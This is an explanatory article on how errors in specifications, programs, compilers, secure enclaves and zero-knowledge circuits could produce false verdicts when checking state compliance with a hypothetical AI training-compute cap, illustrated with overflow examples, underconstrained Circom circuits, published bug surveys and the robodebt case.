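# Bugs in the code that checks AI treaty compliance, in secure enclaves and in zero-knowledge proofs

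## What does compliance-checking code do in an AI agreement?

Compliance-checking code reads a state's private records and outputs a verdict, pass or fail, on whether that state has kept a rule. In an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), the rule might cap the computation used to train a model, or require certain safety tests before a model goes into wide use. The inspected state is the one whose conduct the code checks, and the inspecting state is the one that relies on the verdict. Under a mutual agreement, each party would be both in turn. No known AI treaty uses such code. The idea comes from research proposals, and most practical experience with the underlying technology comes from cryptocurrency and cloud computing.

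States want verification because restraint puts them at a disadvantage if the other side does not share it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties miss a deal they would both prefer, because neither can be sure the other will keep to it. But the evidence that would reassure a rival is often evidence a state has good reason to hide. Model weights, the numbers that a training run produces, are the most obvious case, since anyone who copies them has the model. Training data and training code are valuable too, and military or intelligence agencies will not want a rival to learn what they use AI for.

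Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what it computes, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. Human inspectors inside the building could learn more, but they would leave knowing whatever they had seen. A fixed program can process all of the records and release a single bit. But the inspecting state never sees the evidence, so it cannot catch the program's mistakes by checking the records itself.

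### A cap on training compute

Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10²⁵ operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. The European Union's AI Act already uses this number as a threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more operations than that poses systemic risk, and it puts extra duties on the developer but does not forbid the training. Ansari observes that regulators currently rely on developers to report these figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

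Suppose also that every AI chip issues a digitally signed record each time it completes 10¹⁵ operations for the run. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the secret keys stay inside the chips, the inspected state cannot forge records. A run that uses its whole allowance yields 10¹⁰ records, which the compliance-checking code has to add up.

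This part of the example is invented. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has counters that track operations, but Ansari notes that its designers meant them for debugging and that they are accessible through firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. He classes tamper-resistant metering as "requires R&D", by which he means that the technology is plausible but has no working prototype.

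### From treaty text to verdict

The treaty sentence first has to become a specification, a precise statement of what the code is supposed to compute. For the cap this looks easy. If record *i* reports cᵢ operations and there are n records, then

S = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, and the verdict is "pass" exactly when S ≤ 10²⁵.

The formula doesn't specify which records belong to the run. If a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, somebody must decide whether the lost work counts. They must also decide whether to include later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Ansari lists several known ways around compute thresholds, including fine-tuning below the limit and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A specification can be exact without addressing any of these issues.

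A limit on operations may also fail to capture an aim such as preventing harmful capabilities, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They treat writing good technical rules as an unsolved problem outside their scope. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that checking totals alone will not be enough against covert AI development. The cap is a convenient example for studying checking code, but it may make a poor treaty.

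Programmers then turn the specification into source code. In this case, the program reads the records, checks each signature, discards duplicates, adds the counts and compares the total with the cap. A compiler translates the source into a form that a particular platform can execute, either machine code for a processor or a set of equations for a cryptographic proof. The inspected state runs the compiled program on its private records. The inspecting state receives only the verdict and evidence about the run that it can check for itself.

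An error at any of these stages can reverse the verdict. If the program silently skips records in a format it does not recognise, it may report a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations as below the cap. This is a false pass, a violation reported as compliance. If a chip sends some records twice and the program counts both copies, it may report a run of 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations as above the cap. This is a false alarm, compliance reported as a violation. Cankaya argues that false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the inspecting state treats every technical fault as deliberate cheating, but that detection will no longer deter cheating if cheats can dismiss anomalies as malfunctions.

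### How an enclave supports a verdict

An enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs code the processor's owner cannot read or alter, as long as the hardware and firmware work as intended. Chip makers sell this as confidential computing. Intel and AMD offer versions for server processors, and Nvidia built one into the H100.

For the compute cap, the procedure would be roughly as follows. Both states read the source code in advance, compile it, and compute a hash of the compiled program. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and changing even one character of the program changes it. The inspected state loads the program into an enclave on its own machine. The processor hashes the loaded code and signs a statement containing the hash, using a secret key that ultimately depends on one built into the chip. This signed statement is the attestation. The inspected state then supplies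 its records, encrypted so that only that program on that chip can decrypt them. The program runs and outputs a verdict with a signature that ties it to the attested code. Finally, the inspecting state checks the signatures and compares the attested hash with the one it computed.

A small pilot has already done something close to this. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute worked with the AI developer Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined, using confidential computing to run safety evaluations without exposing confidential material. Those partners were cooperating, but two rival states would have to worry about a chip's manufacturer, its firmware and the people with physical access to it.

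### How a zero-knowledge proof supports a verdict

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A prover makes the proof and a verifier checks it. In an AI agreement, the inspected state would run the prover on any hardware it chose, and the inspecting state would run the verifier.

The mathematics does not work on ordinary programs. Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *ZKP Security Tools and Verification*, explain that developers must first express the computation as polynomial equations over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which large results wrap around. Each equation is a constraint, and the whole set is a circuit. To add up the chip records, the circuit could have one constraint per record,

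sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ + cᵢ,

where sᵢ is the running total after record *i*. Checking signatures takes many more constraints. The comparison with 10²⁵ is not a polynomial equation at all, so the developer has to rebuild it from other equations that have the same effect.

The witness is the set of private values that the prover supplies, in this case the records and all the intermediate totals. A valid proof shows that the prover knows a witness that satisfies every constraint and gives the verdict "pass". The inspecting state relies on a verifying key to know which circuit the proof is about. This key is public data that fixes the circuit, and the state should derive it from the agreed circuit itself.

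Developers can avoid writing a separate circuit for each program by using a zkVM, a circuit that models a processor. They write the check in an ordinary programming language, compile it, and prove that the modelled processor executed it correctly. This spares them much error-prone work, but the compiler and the processor circuit must also be correct.

A proof system should be sound, meaning that nobody can prove a false statement, and complete, meaning that an honest prover can always prove a true one. In practice, soundness allows a negligible chance of error and assumes that the prover cannot break the underlying cryptography. Kolozyan and colleagues trace failures of both properties to the circuit's constraints, which can be too weak, so that the circuit accepts values the intended computation could never produce, or too strict, so that it rejects honest runs.

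A failure of soundness can lead directly to a false pass. A failure of completeness leaves an honest state unable to produce a proof, and the inspecting state then has to decide how to interpret the missing proof. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Under that presumption, a constraint that is slightly too strict would cause a false alarm.

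### What neither method establishes

An AI agreement applies a rule, R, to what the chips really did, f. The compliance-checking code is an agreed program, P, that runs on records, x, that the inspected state supplied. The inspecting state receives a verdict, y, with evidence that y = P(x). To conclude that y = R(f), it also needs to know that P gives the same answer as R on every possible input and that x is a true and complete record of f.

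The inspecting state cannot see the inputs, so it also needs a way to know which inputs the program used. The usual solution is a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. If the inspected state commits to its records beforehand, the program can check that it received the same records, and the verdict then applies only to those records.

| Claim | Enclave with attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
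|---|---|---|
| The agreed code produced this verdict | Yes, if hardware, firmware and keys are secure | Yes, if the proof system is sound and the circuit matches the code |
| It used the committed records | Yes, if the code checks the commitment | Yes, if the circuit checks the commitment |
| The code expresses the treaty rule | No | No |
| The records are true and none is missing | No | No |

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs as both aiming to guarantee that "a (correctly constructed) program does what it is told". This guarantee assumes that the program is correctly constructed. A proof can be valid even if the program computes the wrong thing, and since both methods start from the same specification, a mistake in the specification carries over to both.

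A cap gives the inspected state a motive to withhold records, because every missing record lowers the total. Signatures do not prevent this. Numbering each chip's records consecutively would reveal missing ones, but not chips that the state never declared.

### What proposals for AI agreements say about the code

Baker and colleagues describe what else must be verified for the checking code's result to mean anything. Drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews, they consider AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months and divide verification into four tasks. The inspecting state must establish that declared uses of computing power are accurate, that those uses comply with the rules, that declared data centres do no substantial undeclared work, and that no large data centres are hidden. Adding up chip records and comparing the total with the cap is part of the second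 task. A state intent on cheating would exploit the weakest check, so excellent code would achieve little if the state could easily run a hidden data centre.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for these tasks. The first is enclaves and related security features in AI chips. Two others use separate equipment, with taps on the network between chips and sensors for quantities such as power use. The remaining three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer, fully developed, could cover all four tasks, so an error in one would not necessarily defeat verification. The technical layers are currently less mature, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent them until research and infrastructure advance substantially. They expect the personnel-based layers could offer some assurance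 fairly soon.

Researchers disagree about how much verification can rely on enclaves. Harack and colleagues base one of their two main schemes on the confidential computing features of existing chips, combined with inspected hardware and a neutral data centre that both sides help to secure. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or even the vendors' own. His first choice is for each side to re-run randomly sampled workloads on its own equipment, inside an isolated facility. His second choice is zero-knowledge proofs, if they mature.

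The main obstacle to using proofs is the amount of computation they need. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that proofs about language models also require the same computation to give exactly the same result each time, but rounding on AI chips can make the results differ. Both problems are most serious when the proof covers the AI computation itself. Adding whole numbers raises no rounding problem and takes very little computation compared with the training run, although checking ten billion signatures would still be a heavy load for a proof system.

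Estimates of maturity depend on what is being assessed. Ansari rates enclaves on AI chips as "requires R&D" for treaty use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a timeline of one to four years for a scheme in which an enclave attests that a classifier approved by an international body has screened a model's inputs and outputs. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort.

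None of these timetables establishes whether the checking code would be correct. Baker and colleagues say verification is secure only if the inspecting side's software is implemented correctly. They suggest test cases, attack exercises by outside experts and formal verification (a machine-checked mathematical proof that code meets a specification), but describe all three as technically ambitious where the assurance must be strong. They also warn that programmers may need a great deal of foresight to write a test that is fixed entirely in advance. Harack and colleagues propose that the two sides review the code together. Cankaya sets a stricter standard, under which a state should distrust any software that is neither formally verifiable nor made domestically. A program that two rivals wrote jointly would meet this standard only if it were simple enough to verify formally.

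## How can one mistake defeat both an enclave and a zero-knowledge proof?

Because enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs have so little in common, a treaty might require both as a precaution and accept a "pass" only when both produce one. This would help against a flaw in either one, but not against a mistake in a program that both run or in the rule that the program implements.

### Three kinds of error

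In the table below, a platform is the enclave or proof system that runs the compliance-checking code.

| Kind of error | Where the mistake lies | Example for the compute cap | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification error | In the agreed rule | The rule leaves out fine-tuning | Every platform |
| Program error | In the source code, which departs from the specification | The total stops growing | Every platform that runs this program |
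| Platform error | In the enclave or the proof system | A missing constraint or a firmware flaw | That platform only |

Suppose, for illustration, that the specification, the program and the platform each have a 1% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, and that any error lets a violation pass. With one platform, the chance of a false pass is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If an enclave and a zkVM run the same program, both platforms would have to fail together, and the chance of that is 0.01%. But the specification and the program can still be wrong, so the overall chance of a false pass only falls to about 2%, and a third platform would barely change it.

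Compilers don't fit neatly into the table because a compiler bug can affect several platforms or only one. If the compiler mistranslates the source code, a zkVM can produce a valid proof of a computation that nobody wrote. In *Proving the Wrong Program*, Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) collected 88 known bugs of this type in the tools that compile Rust, the language most zkVM programs use. They found that 48 of the bugs caused wrong outputs on the zkVM SP1 and 46 on another, Jolt. All 15 of the bugs in the Rust compiler's own code that affected one zkVM also affected the other. When a bug did not affect a zkVM, it was usually because compiling for that zkVM never ran the faulty compiler code. Some bugs, for example, needed processor instructions that the zkVM lacks.

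These compiler bugs rarely affected existing programs by accident. Tan and colleagues built 13 programs from ten SP1 projects with both the buggy and the repaired compilers. The two compiled files were identical in 447 of 552 comparisons, and in the other 105 the researchers found no difference in behaviour on the inputs they tried. When nobody is trying to exploit the compiler, ordinary mistakes in the source code are probably a greater worry than compiler bugs.

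### A total that stops growing

The program for the compute cap has to add up about ten billion records of 10¹⁵ operations each. A programmer might store the total as a 32-bit floating-point number, a format common in AI software. The format can represent numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is more than enough for a total of 10²⁵. But it keeps only 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, so the gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow.

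Just above 2⁷⁴, which is about 1.9 × 10²², the gap is 2⁵¹, or about 2.25 × 10¹⁵. Half of this gap is about 1.13 × 10¹⁵, which is more than one record adds. The processor rounds each sum to the nearest number it can represent, so

2⁷⁴ + 10¹⁵ → 2⁷⁴.

The total gets stuck after about 17 million records, at roughly 0.2% of the cap, so the program outputs "pass" however long the run continues. A simple test could easily miss the problem. If a tester simulates a violation with twelve records of 10²⁴ operations each, the program adds them up to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and correctly reports a violation.

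Suppose the inspected state trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and submits all twelve billion records, all genuine. In an enclave, the attested hash matches the agreed program, the signatures are valid, and the verdict is "pass". That verdict is wrong, even though the inspecting state has sound evidence that the agreed program produced it from these records.

A zkVM would give the same result. RISC Zero's *Guest Optimization Guide* explains that the company's zkVM has no floating-point instructions and emulates floating-point arithmetic in software. If the emulation follows the usual rounding rules, the total stops at the same value. The proof is still valid because the modelled processor executed the program correctly.

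The guide recommends integers over floating-point numbers where possible, because a basic floating-point operation takes 60 to 140 cycles in this zkVM and an integer operation takes one or two. But an unsigned 64-bit integer counter can only hold numbers below 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so it wraps around to a small number on the 18,447th record and keeps wrapping throughout the run. The final total is always far below the cap, so every run passes.

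Wrapping is also correct behaviour for the processor that a zkVM models. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) gives the constraint for an addition as

result = first input + second input (mod 2³²),

where "mod 2³²" means that the result starts again from zero when it reaches 2³². A 64-bit counter on such a processor occupies two 32-bit registers, but it wraps for the same reason. A compiler might catch this mistake, since 10²⁵ does not fit into 64 bits either and the comparison would be invalid as written. It would give no warning if the programmer converted the total to a wider format just before comparing it.

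Both mistakes are easy to correct once someone notices them. A 128-bit integer holds the exact total with plenty of room.

A hand-written circuit could avoid both. Its constraint sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ + cᵢ adds numbers exactly in a finite field. A commonly used field has about 2²⁵⁴ elements, so a total near 10²⁵ would not wrap around. The inspected state could not prove a "pass" for its run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the treaty also required an enclave, the enclave's "pass" would conflict with the missing proof, and someone would have to investigate.

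This protection depends on the size of the field. For speed, some proof systems use fields of about 2³¹ elements, so one element can't hold even a single record of 10¹⁵. The developer then has to split each number into pieces and carry digits between them. Of the 70 real-world circuit bugs that Kolozyan and colleagues studied, four were mistakes of this general type, involving field arithmetic. Writing a circuit by hand also brings back the risk of missing constraints.

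### Shared programs in cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency networks already run the same program on different platforms. Taiko is a network that processes transactions separately and records the results on Ethereum, a larger blockchain. According to Taiko's *Multi proofs*, the network's Intel SGX enclave "runs the same code that would be executed on a zkVM". An error in this code would affect both the enclave and the zkVM.

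Taiko has since made its proofs more varied. L2BEAT, a website that monitors such networks, reports that Taiko now requires two of four possible proofs, including at least one from a zkVM. Two of the four come from enclave versions built on the Ethereum programs Geth and Reth, and the other two come from zkVMs, SP1 and RISC Zero's. Because Geth and Reth are different programs, an error in one need not exist in the other. But the rule also accepts one proof from each zkVM, and those two proofs may well share a program.

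Ethereum has long had several independently written programs for processing transactions, and a bug in just one can be expensive. *Proving and Rewarding Client Diversity to Strengthen Resilience of Blockchain Networks* (2024) cites a 2020 bug that led to 30 blocks of transactions being wrongly accepted and a loss of about US$8.6 million.

An audit competition entry, *zk proof program uses a non canonical precompile table breaking soundness* (oxeix, 2026), reports a program error inside a zkVM. The competition covered a release candidate of software for Base, another network that settles on Ethereum. According to the entry, the program Base runs on SP1 used an outdated table of charges. For one type of signature check, it charged 3,450 units of gas, the network's measure of computation, when the new rules required 6,900. A call with 5,000 units would fail on an ordinary Base computer but succeed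 inside the proof, so SP1 could produce a valid proof of a result that no honest computer on the network would reach. The submitter rated the consequences as critical, but the entry's title lists the bug as medium, and the entry reports no exploitation.

Comparing zkVMs with each other does not expose this kind of error. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes a tool that runs one program on many zkVMs and a reference simulator, then reports any important disagreement. It has found seven bugs in three zkVMs. But if the program is wrong, every zkVM that works correctly will produce the same wrong answer, so the tool will find no disagreement. Even a fully verified zkVM would not correct the program, and Kolozyan and colleagues treat checking that program as a mostly separate task.

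### When the agreed rule is wrong

A second, independently written program can reveal a bug in the first, but not an error in the specification that both follow. Suppose the specification treats fine-tuning as a new training run. A state trains a model with 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tunes it with another 0.5 × 10²⁵. Each run is below the cap, but the total of 1.4 × 10²⁵ exceeds it. An enclave, a zkVM and a hand-written circuit that follow this specification would all pass both runs.

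The same happens if the specification tells the program to add up records from declared sites only. A state could do 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations at declared sites and 0.4 × 10²⁵ elsewhere. Counting only declared sites need not be a mistake if the treaty has other ways to find undeclared ones, but it is a mistake if the negotiators believe that "pass" refers to the whole run.

There is no real example from an AI treaty, but Australia's "robodebt" scheme shows how a faulty rule can remain in use after an official review. In 2016 Centrelink, the agency that pays social security benefits, began using an automated system to look for overpayments. The system compared the earnings people had reported with income data from the tax office. If someone did not supply earnings for each fortnight, it filled the gaps with an average.

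Suppose a person earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and received benefits, with no earnings, for the other half. The tax data show A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have earned money while claiming benefits and to owe money. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that averaging assumed people earned a stable income all year. This was unlikely for many people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

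In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), examined the system's business rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the agency had at the time. He warned that averaging had overstated some debts, and he criticised how the agency explained the system to the public. But he largely took the rules as given when he checked the calculation against them, and he did not examine the policy behind the system.

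The government later admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), it claimed at least A$1.763 billion of these debts from about 433,000 people. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) describes another unlawful calculation rule the agency used, income apportionment, which affected almost three million people and debts worth A$4.31 billion.

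Electricity meters are an example from measurement, although the fault lay in their sensors and design, not purely in software. In 2017, researchers at the University of Twente reported that five of the nine electronic meters they tested read much too high, by up to 582% in some set-ups, and two read 30% too low. All were certified and met the legal requirements, but those requirements did not allow enough for modern dimmers and energy-saving lamps, which draw current irregularly. The standard inspection had the same gap, so a customer who paid for one could be told that a faulty meter was working properly.

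In both cases, people had a reason to complain when the error went against them. The Ombudsman received 241 complaints about the debt system in three months, and people could check its claims against their own payslips. A household whose meter reads too low has no reason to complain. An AI treaty would have the same imbalance. An inspected state knows its own records and will protest a false alarm, but a false pass harms the inspecting state, which cannot see those records.

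### Is a compute cap simple enough to get right?

A compute cap fits into one sentence, and a program for adding up records could be quite short. Two competent teams could read every line of it, and they would have a good chance of noticing a 32-bit total. This is a strong reason to keep compliance rules simple. But the sentence is only short because it leaves so much undefined. A workable cap has to settle at least the following:

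- What counts as one operation. AI chips often multiply and add in a single step, which could count as one operation or two.
- Whether low-precision arithmetic counts in full. A chip can perform many more 8-bit operations per second than 32-bit ones.
- Whether repeated work counts. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, which can add about a third to the arithmetic. Baker and colleagues outline options for accounting when operations are duplicated.
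- Where a run begins and ends. Besides restarts and fine-tuning, the rule has to cover small trial runs and further training of models that existed before the treaty.
- Whether to include computation by other models, such as the stronger model in distillation.
- Which sites and chips the cap covers, including chips that a state rents abroad.
- What happens to incomplete records. If a chip's counter returns to zero at the end of each job, a developer could split a run into jobs of just under 10¹⁵ operations and generate no records at all.
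- What the verdict should be if records are damaged or missing.

The first choice alone can double a run's total from 0.6 × 10²⁵ operations to 1.2 × 10²⁵. Negotiators could settle every item on the list, but each state would have an incentive to prefer definitions that suit its own models and chips. Negotiators would also have to keep the definitions up to date. If new chips used a number format that the treaty didn't mention, code that was correct when the states signed could start to give wrong verdicts, even if nobody had changed it.

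## What is an underconstrained circuit, and how does a false statement pass it?

A circuit is underconstrained when its constraints are too weak, which can let a prover make a valid proof of a false statement. If a circuit that checks a compute cap were missing one equation in its final comparison, the inspected state could prove "pass" for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations that exceeded the cap. This could happen even if negotiators had settled every definition in the cap and the circuit added up the chip records exactly.

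### Computing a value and constraining it

A developer who writes a circuit by hand has to write both a witness generator, which is an ordinary program that computes the private values, and the constraints that those values must satisfy. Kolozyan and colleagues point out that the developer has to keep the two consistent. The verifier relies only on the constraints, because the witness generator runs on the prover's own machine, where a dishonest prover can alter it or substitute different values.

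Circom, one of the most widely used circuit languages, has separate operators for these jobs:

- `a <-- b` computes a value for `a` but adds no constraint.
- `a === b` adds the constraint a = b but does not assign a value.
- `a <== b` does both.

Developers can't use `<==` for every calculation, because some don't fit into a constraint. According to Circom's *Constraint Generation*, every constraint must have the form A × B + C = 0, where A, B and C are sums of values multiplied by constants. Division does not have this form, so to divide b by c, the developer writes `a <-- b/c` and then adds the constraint a × c = b. Without the added constraint, the prover can choose any value for a. Even with it, the prover can still choose any value for a if b and c are both zero, because a × 0 = 0.

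Circom's *Signals & Variables* calls use of the assign-only operator "the most common source of programming buggy ZK-protocols using circom". Since version 2.0.8, the compiler has warned developers who use it where `<==` would have worked. The warning does not cover cases like division, where the developer needs the operator and has to remember to add the constraint.

A missing constraint can be hard to spot. zkSecurity's *Common Circom Pitfalls and How to Dodge Them, Part 1* gives the example of a small circuit that should output 1 if its input is zero and 0 otherwise. It needs two equations:

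out = 1 − in × inv

in × out = 0

For a non-zero input, the honest witness generator sets inv to 1/in, so the output is 0. If the developer leaves out the second equation, a prover with the input 42 can instead set inv to 0 and out to 1. These values satisfy the first equation, so the prover can prove that 42 is zero. A reviewer could easily miss this bug because the remaining equation contains all three values.

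A free value is a bug only if it lets the prover change something that the verifier relies on. In the correct version of the same circuit, inv can be anything when the input is zero, but the output is still 1. *zkFuzz* (2025) reports that earlier tools, which matched patterns in the code, wrongly flagged this circuit as faulty.

### A comparison modulo 97

The final step of the compute cap is a comparison, which needs more care than addition because numbers in a finite field wrap around. The integers modulo 97, for example, run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 96 + 1 = 0. Negative numbers wrap around too, so −5 is the same as 92, because 92 + 5 = 97, which is 0 in this field.

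Suppose the rule is that x must be at most 15. Numbers that go round in a circle have no natural order, so the circuit cannot compare x with 15 directly. Instead, the prover has to write the difference 15 − x in four binary digits, b₀ to b₃:

b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ = 15 − x (mod 97)

bᵢ(bᵢ − 1) = 0, for each of the four digits

The second line forces each digit to be 0 or 1, because a product modulo a prime is zero only if one of its factors is zero. Four such digits can express any whole number from 0 to 15 and nothing else. If x is 11, the difference is 4, so the prover sets b₂ to 1 and the others to 0. If x is 20, the difference is −5, which is 92 modulo 97. That is more than 15, so the prover has no valid witness.

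If the developer forgets the equations bᵢ(bᵢ − 1) = 0, the prover can set b₀ to 92 and the other three "bits" to 0. The first equation becomes 92 = 92, and the verifier accepts the proof that 20 is at most 15. This works for every x, since the prover can always put the whole difference into b₀. The verifier cannot see that b₀ is 92, because a zero-knowledge proof hides the witness.

The developer can also get every bit equation right and still allow too many bits. With seven bits, the prover can write 92 honestly as 64 + 16 + 8 + 4. The number of bits decides which values of x pass:

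| Bits allowed | Largest difference | Values of x that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 to 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 to 15 |
| 5 | 31 | 0 to 15 and 81 to 96 |
| 6 | 63 | 0 to 15 and 49 to 96 |
| 7 | 127 | All |

Four bits are exactly right here because 15 is the largest four-bit number. Most caps don't have this convenient form. If the cap were 10, four bits would let through 0 to 10 but also 92 to 96. The circuit then needs a second check, that x itself fits into n bits, where n is large enough for the cap. The difference between the cap and x must now lie between −(2ⁿ − 1) and 2ⁿ − 1. A negative difference wraps around to a large number near the modulus p, and the circuit must not be able to express that number in n bits. This is guaranteed if

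2ⁿ⁺¹ ≤ p.

For p = 97, n can be at most 5. The compute cap of 10²⁵ needs 84 bits, far below the limit in a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements, but the developer still has to restrict both the total and the difference to 84 bits. If the circuit allowed 254 bits for the difference, it would accept a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just as allowing seven bits let x = 20 pass.

Circom's standard library includes a circuit that compares two n-bit numbers and rejects any n above 252. zkSecurity explains that with a larger n, n + 1 bits could express numbers beyond the modulus, so some numbers could be written in two ways. But the circuit does not check that its inputs fit into n bits. To test whether a is less than b, it splits a + 2ⁿ − b into n + 1 bits and outputs "yes" if the top bit is 0. Modulo 97 with n = 5, comparing 90, which does not fit into 5 bits, with 16 gives 90 + 32 − 16 = 106, which wraps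 around to 9. The top bit of 9 is 0, so the circuit accepts the false statement that 90 is less than 16.

This circuit gives exactly one answer for each pair of inputs, but the answer is wrong. That fits what Kolozyan and colleagues call a semantic mismatch. They contrast it with nondeterminism, in which the constraints allow several outputs for the same input, and report that most detection tools focus on nondeterminism.

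### Why ordinary tests miss missing constraints

A tester normally picks some inputs, runs the witness generator and checks whether the circuit accepts the result. When the four-bit circuit lacks its bit equations, the generator still produces the correct bits for x = 11, a compliant value, and the circuit accepts them. For x = 20, a violation, the generator computes 92 and keeps the last four binary digits, which make 12. The circuit rejects this witness because 12 is not 92. Both results are correct, so the tester sees no bug. The circuit would accept x = 20 with b₀ = 92, but the generator never produces that witness, so someone has to write it in deliberately.

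Assertions can make a faulty circuit look safer than it is. In Circom, `assert` stops the witness generator if a condition fails, but it adds no constraint to the circuit. zkSecurity replaced an equation requiring a value to be 0 or 1 with an assertion of the same condition, then tried 42. The software gave the same error as before, but the circuit now had one constraint instead of two. A dishonest prover could delete the assertion and make the proof.

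Mistakes in the number of bits are easier to catch because the honest generator can reveal them. In the seven-bit circuit, the generator correctly writes 92 for x = 20, and the circuit accepts this violation. With five bits, a tester who tried every value from 16 to 80 would see only rejections and would have to try values above 80 to find the error. Too many bits can also give one number two representations. In seven bits, 4 can be written as 4 or as 101, which equals 4 modulo 97. The honest generator never writes 101, so ordinary tests will not show whether a later part of the circuit relies on each number having only one representation.

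*Lie to Me* (Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2026) reports a real bug of this type in Noir, another circuit language. The test program multiplied a point on an elliptic curve by the input. It returned 123 if the result was the "point at infinity", which plays the role of zero, and 42 otherwise. The correct output was 123 for input 0 and 42 for input 1. Noir's library constrained the point's coordinates but did not require the flag that marks the point at infinity to match them. A prover could keep input 1 and its correct coordinates, switch the flag and prove the output 123. Honest runs always set the flag correctly, so they did not reveal the bug. The developers have since fixed it.

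To find such bugs, Watzinger and colleagues combine the input of one honest run with the output of another and mix the intermediate values. A correct circuit must reject the result. Random changes to a witness are less useful because the circuit usually rejects them for violating some unrelated constraint. With the same testing budget, a tool that relied on valid runs found none of the soundness failures that the mixed witnesses revealed. Two states could therefore jointly run a treaty-checking circuit on thousands of genuine records, get the right verdict every time, and still miss a flaw that either could exploit.

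Using a zkVM shifts the problem to the people who write the zkVM's circuit. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (Takahashi, Jana and Yang, 2026) gives a test of whether that circuit is correct. For a fixed program and input, the constraints should accept exactly one execution record, ignoring differences such as empty padding rows. If they accept more than one, the circuit is underconstrained, and if they accept none, it is overconstrained. In the paper's simplified example, a missing constraint lets a processor record either 4 or 7 as the sum of 3 and 1. A compliance program written for that processor could have no bugs and still produce a false total.

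### The 141 vulnerabilities in the 2024 survey

*SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collects 141 vulnerabilities reported from 2018 to 2024 in systems that use SNARKs, a family of proofs that are short and quick to check. Of these, 101 came from security audits, 24 from bug trackers and 16 from public disclosures. The survey sorts them by the layer that contained the bug and the property that the bug broke. Zero-knowledge failures, which leak private data, are the rarest.

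| Layer | What it does | Soundness | Completeness | Zero knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Expresses the computation as equations | 94 | 5 | 0 | 99 |
| Frontend | Compiles the circuit and computes the witness | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Backend | Sets up keys, makes proofs and checks them | 17 | 3 | 3 | 23 |
| Integration | Connects the proof to the rest of the application | 11 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
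| All layers | | 124 | 14 | 3 | 141 |

The paper's counts for the circuit layer are slightly inconsistent, with its text giving 95 soundness bugs and 4 completeness bugs. On either count, almost nine in ten of all the vulnerabilities could let someone prove a false statement.

Of the 99 circuit bugs, 95 were underconstrained circuits, one was an overconstrained circuit and three were errors in computing the witness. Chaliasos and colleagues trace most of the 99 to five causes:

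- Wrong translation of program logic into constraints (34 bugs). Developers may simplify a condition to save constraints, for example, and overlook a rare case.
- Missing constraints on inputs (25). A comparison circuit at Scroll, a network that settles on Ethereum, did not check that certain values fitted into a byte. It left this to the circuits that used it, whose developers assumed that the comparison had already done it.
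- Values assigned but not constrained (14). A hash circuit used by Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixing service, computed its output with `<--`. The repair was to write `<==`.
- Unsafe reuse of a circuit (9). A library called circom-pairing ran ten comparisons to check that numbers were in range, but it never required any of the answers to be "yes".
- Errors in field arithmetic (8), such as numbers that wrap around unexpectedly.

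Design mistakes, other programming errors and two rarer causes account for the remaining nine. If a treaty circuit repeated the circom-pairing mistake and checked the signature on each chip record without requiring the check to succeed, the inspected state could replace genuine records with invented ones that showed smaller counts.

Chaliasos and colleagues point out that usually only the prover can exploit a soundness bug in a circuit. Some blockchain networks reduce this risk by letting only approved parties make proofs. A treaty can't rely on this if the inspected state must make the proof from its own secret records, because the prover is then the party with a reason to cheat.

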